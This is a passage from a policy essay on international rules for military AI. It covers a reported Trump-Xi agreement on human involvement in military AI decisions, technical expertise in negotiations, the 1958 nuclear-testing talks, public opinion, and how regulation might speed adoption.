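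The most relevant agreement came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A single drone that chose its own target, as Ukraine says happened in Zaporizhzhia, would violate the first version but probably not the second, since few people would call one drone a major operation.

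Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Both militaries' doctrines already say much the same, so neither side gives anything up by making the promise, and it shouldn't reassure a suspicious rival much. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The dialogue might become more valuable than the promise if officials use it to define "involved" and "major" and to work out what evidence each side would accept. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

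### Can negotiators judge technical claims?

Diplomats who can't distinguish a guidance module from a system that selects targets can't judge whether a concession is meaningful. The expert group's mandate asked states to bring legal, military and technological expertise, and in den Bosch said that working through a shared draft helped delegates move beyond stating political positions. But small states can't send an engineer to every session. The elements delegates agreed on also include the idea that people must be able to understand how a weapon will behave in different circumstances. Even a neural network's developers can do this only partly.

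Nuclear testing is a more encouraging case. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect secret nuclear tests. New American data then suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and the two sides argued about inspections for years. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions, but not underground. The two sides still didn't trust each other, but shared technical knowledge showed them which tests they could ban without trust.

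A similar meeting on military AI could test the scheme of records and fingerprints. One team would cheat, with unrecorded strikes or staged videos, and another would try to catch it. The result would make it possible to estimate d, which nobody can do at present. It might also disappoint those who hope for a treaty, because experts who understand the technology will see more ways around a rule.

Even before the technical questions, the term "super intelligence" makes the scope of Bessent's agreement unclear. The agreement covers the network that steers a drone if the term is simply the new American word for AI, but it covers no weapon now in use if the term has its usual meaning of a system far more capable than people.

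### Do publics move their governments?

Opinion surveys are a poor guide to the positions governments take in Geneva. Most Americans opposed autonomous weapons in the 2013 poll, but their government has resisted binding rules. British respondents were the least accepting of a fully autonomous weapon in the nine-country survey, yet in September the British delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and did not call for a treaty. Chinese respondents supported military AI more than Europeans did, but China's delegate said in September that China supports developing rules.

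Public opinion moved governments to act on land mines when campaigners could show voters thousands of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons have few known victims, and investigators need captured electronics to establish that a machine chose the target. Public dislike of these weapons may matter more in states that already want a treaty and have no immediate plans to buy the weapons it would ban.

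### Rules that speed adoption

Campaigners usually hope that rules will slow the spread of military AI. A ban on weapons that select human targets would do so if states obeyed it, but rules about how to test and supervise AI might speed it up. The senior American officers Lushenko surveyed trusted AI more with international regulation than without it. An officer who knows that a system has passed an agreed test, and that following the rules offers some protection from blame, has less reason to leave it switched off. Common rules could also help supply the doctrine and training that the warship captain lacked.

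The size of this effect is unknown, but the invented adoption curve can illustrate it. If rules raised the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.5, adoption would spread from 5 percent of a force's units to half in 5.9 years instead of 7.4. Risk compensation could cancel the safety gain. If the same rules halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, but the army let software pick twice as many targets, it would hit as many wrong ones as before. The effect on civilians would depend on whether the extra strikes replaced more error-prone strikes by people or were ones that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

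Governments that want military AI therefore have their own reason to accept some rules, and this may be the most likely route to an agreement. But a government that only wants its soldiers to use the software can write the rules at home, because American regulation earned almost as much trust from the officers in Lushenko's study as international regulation did. A shared agreement could also reassure the rival, who will see AI spreading faster through the other army and will want to know that someone is still testing it.
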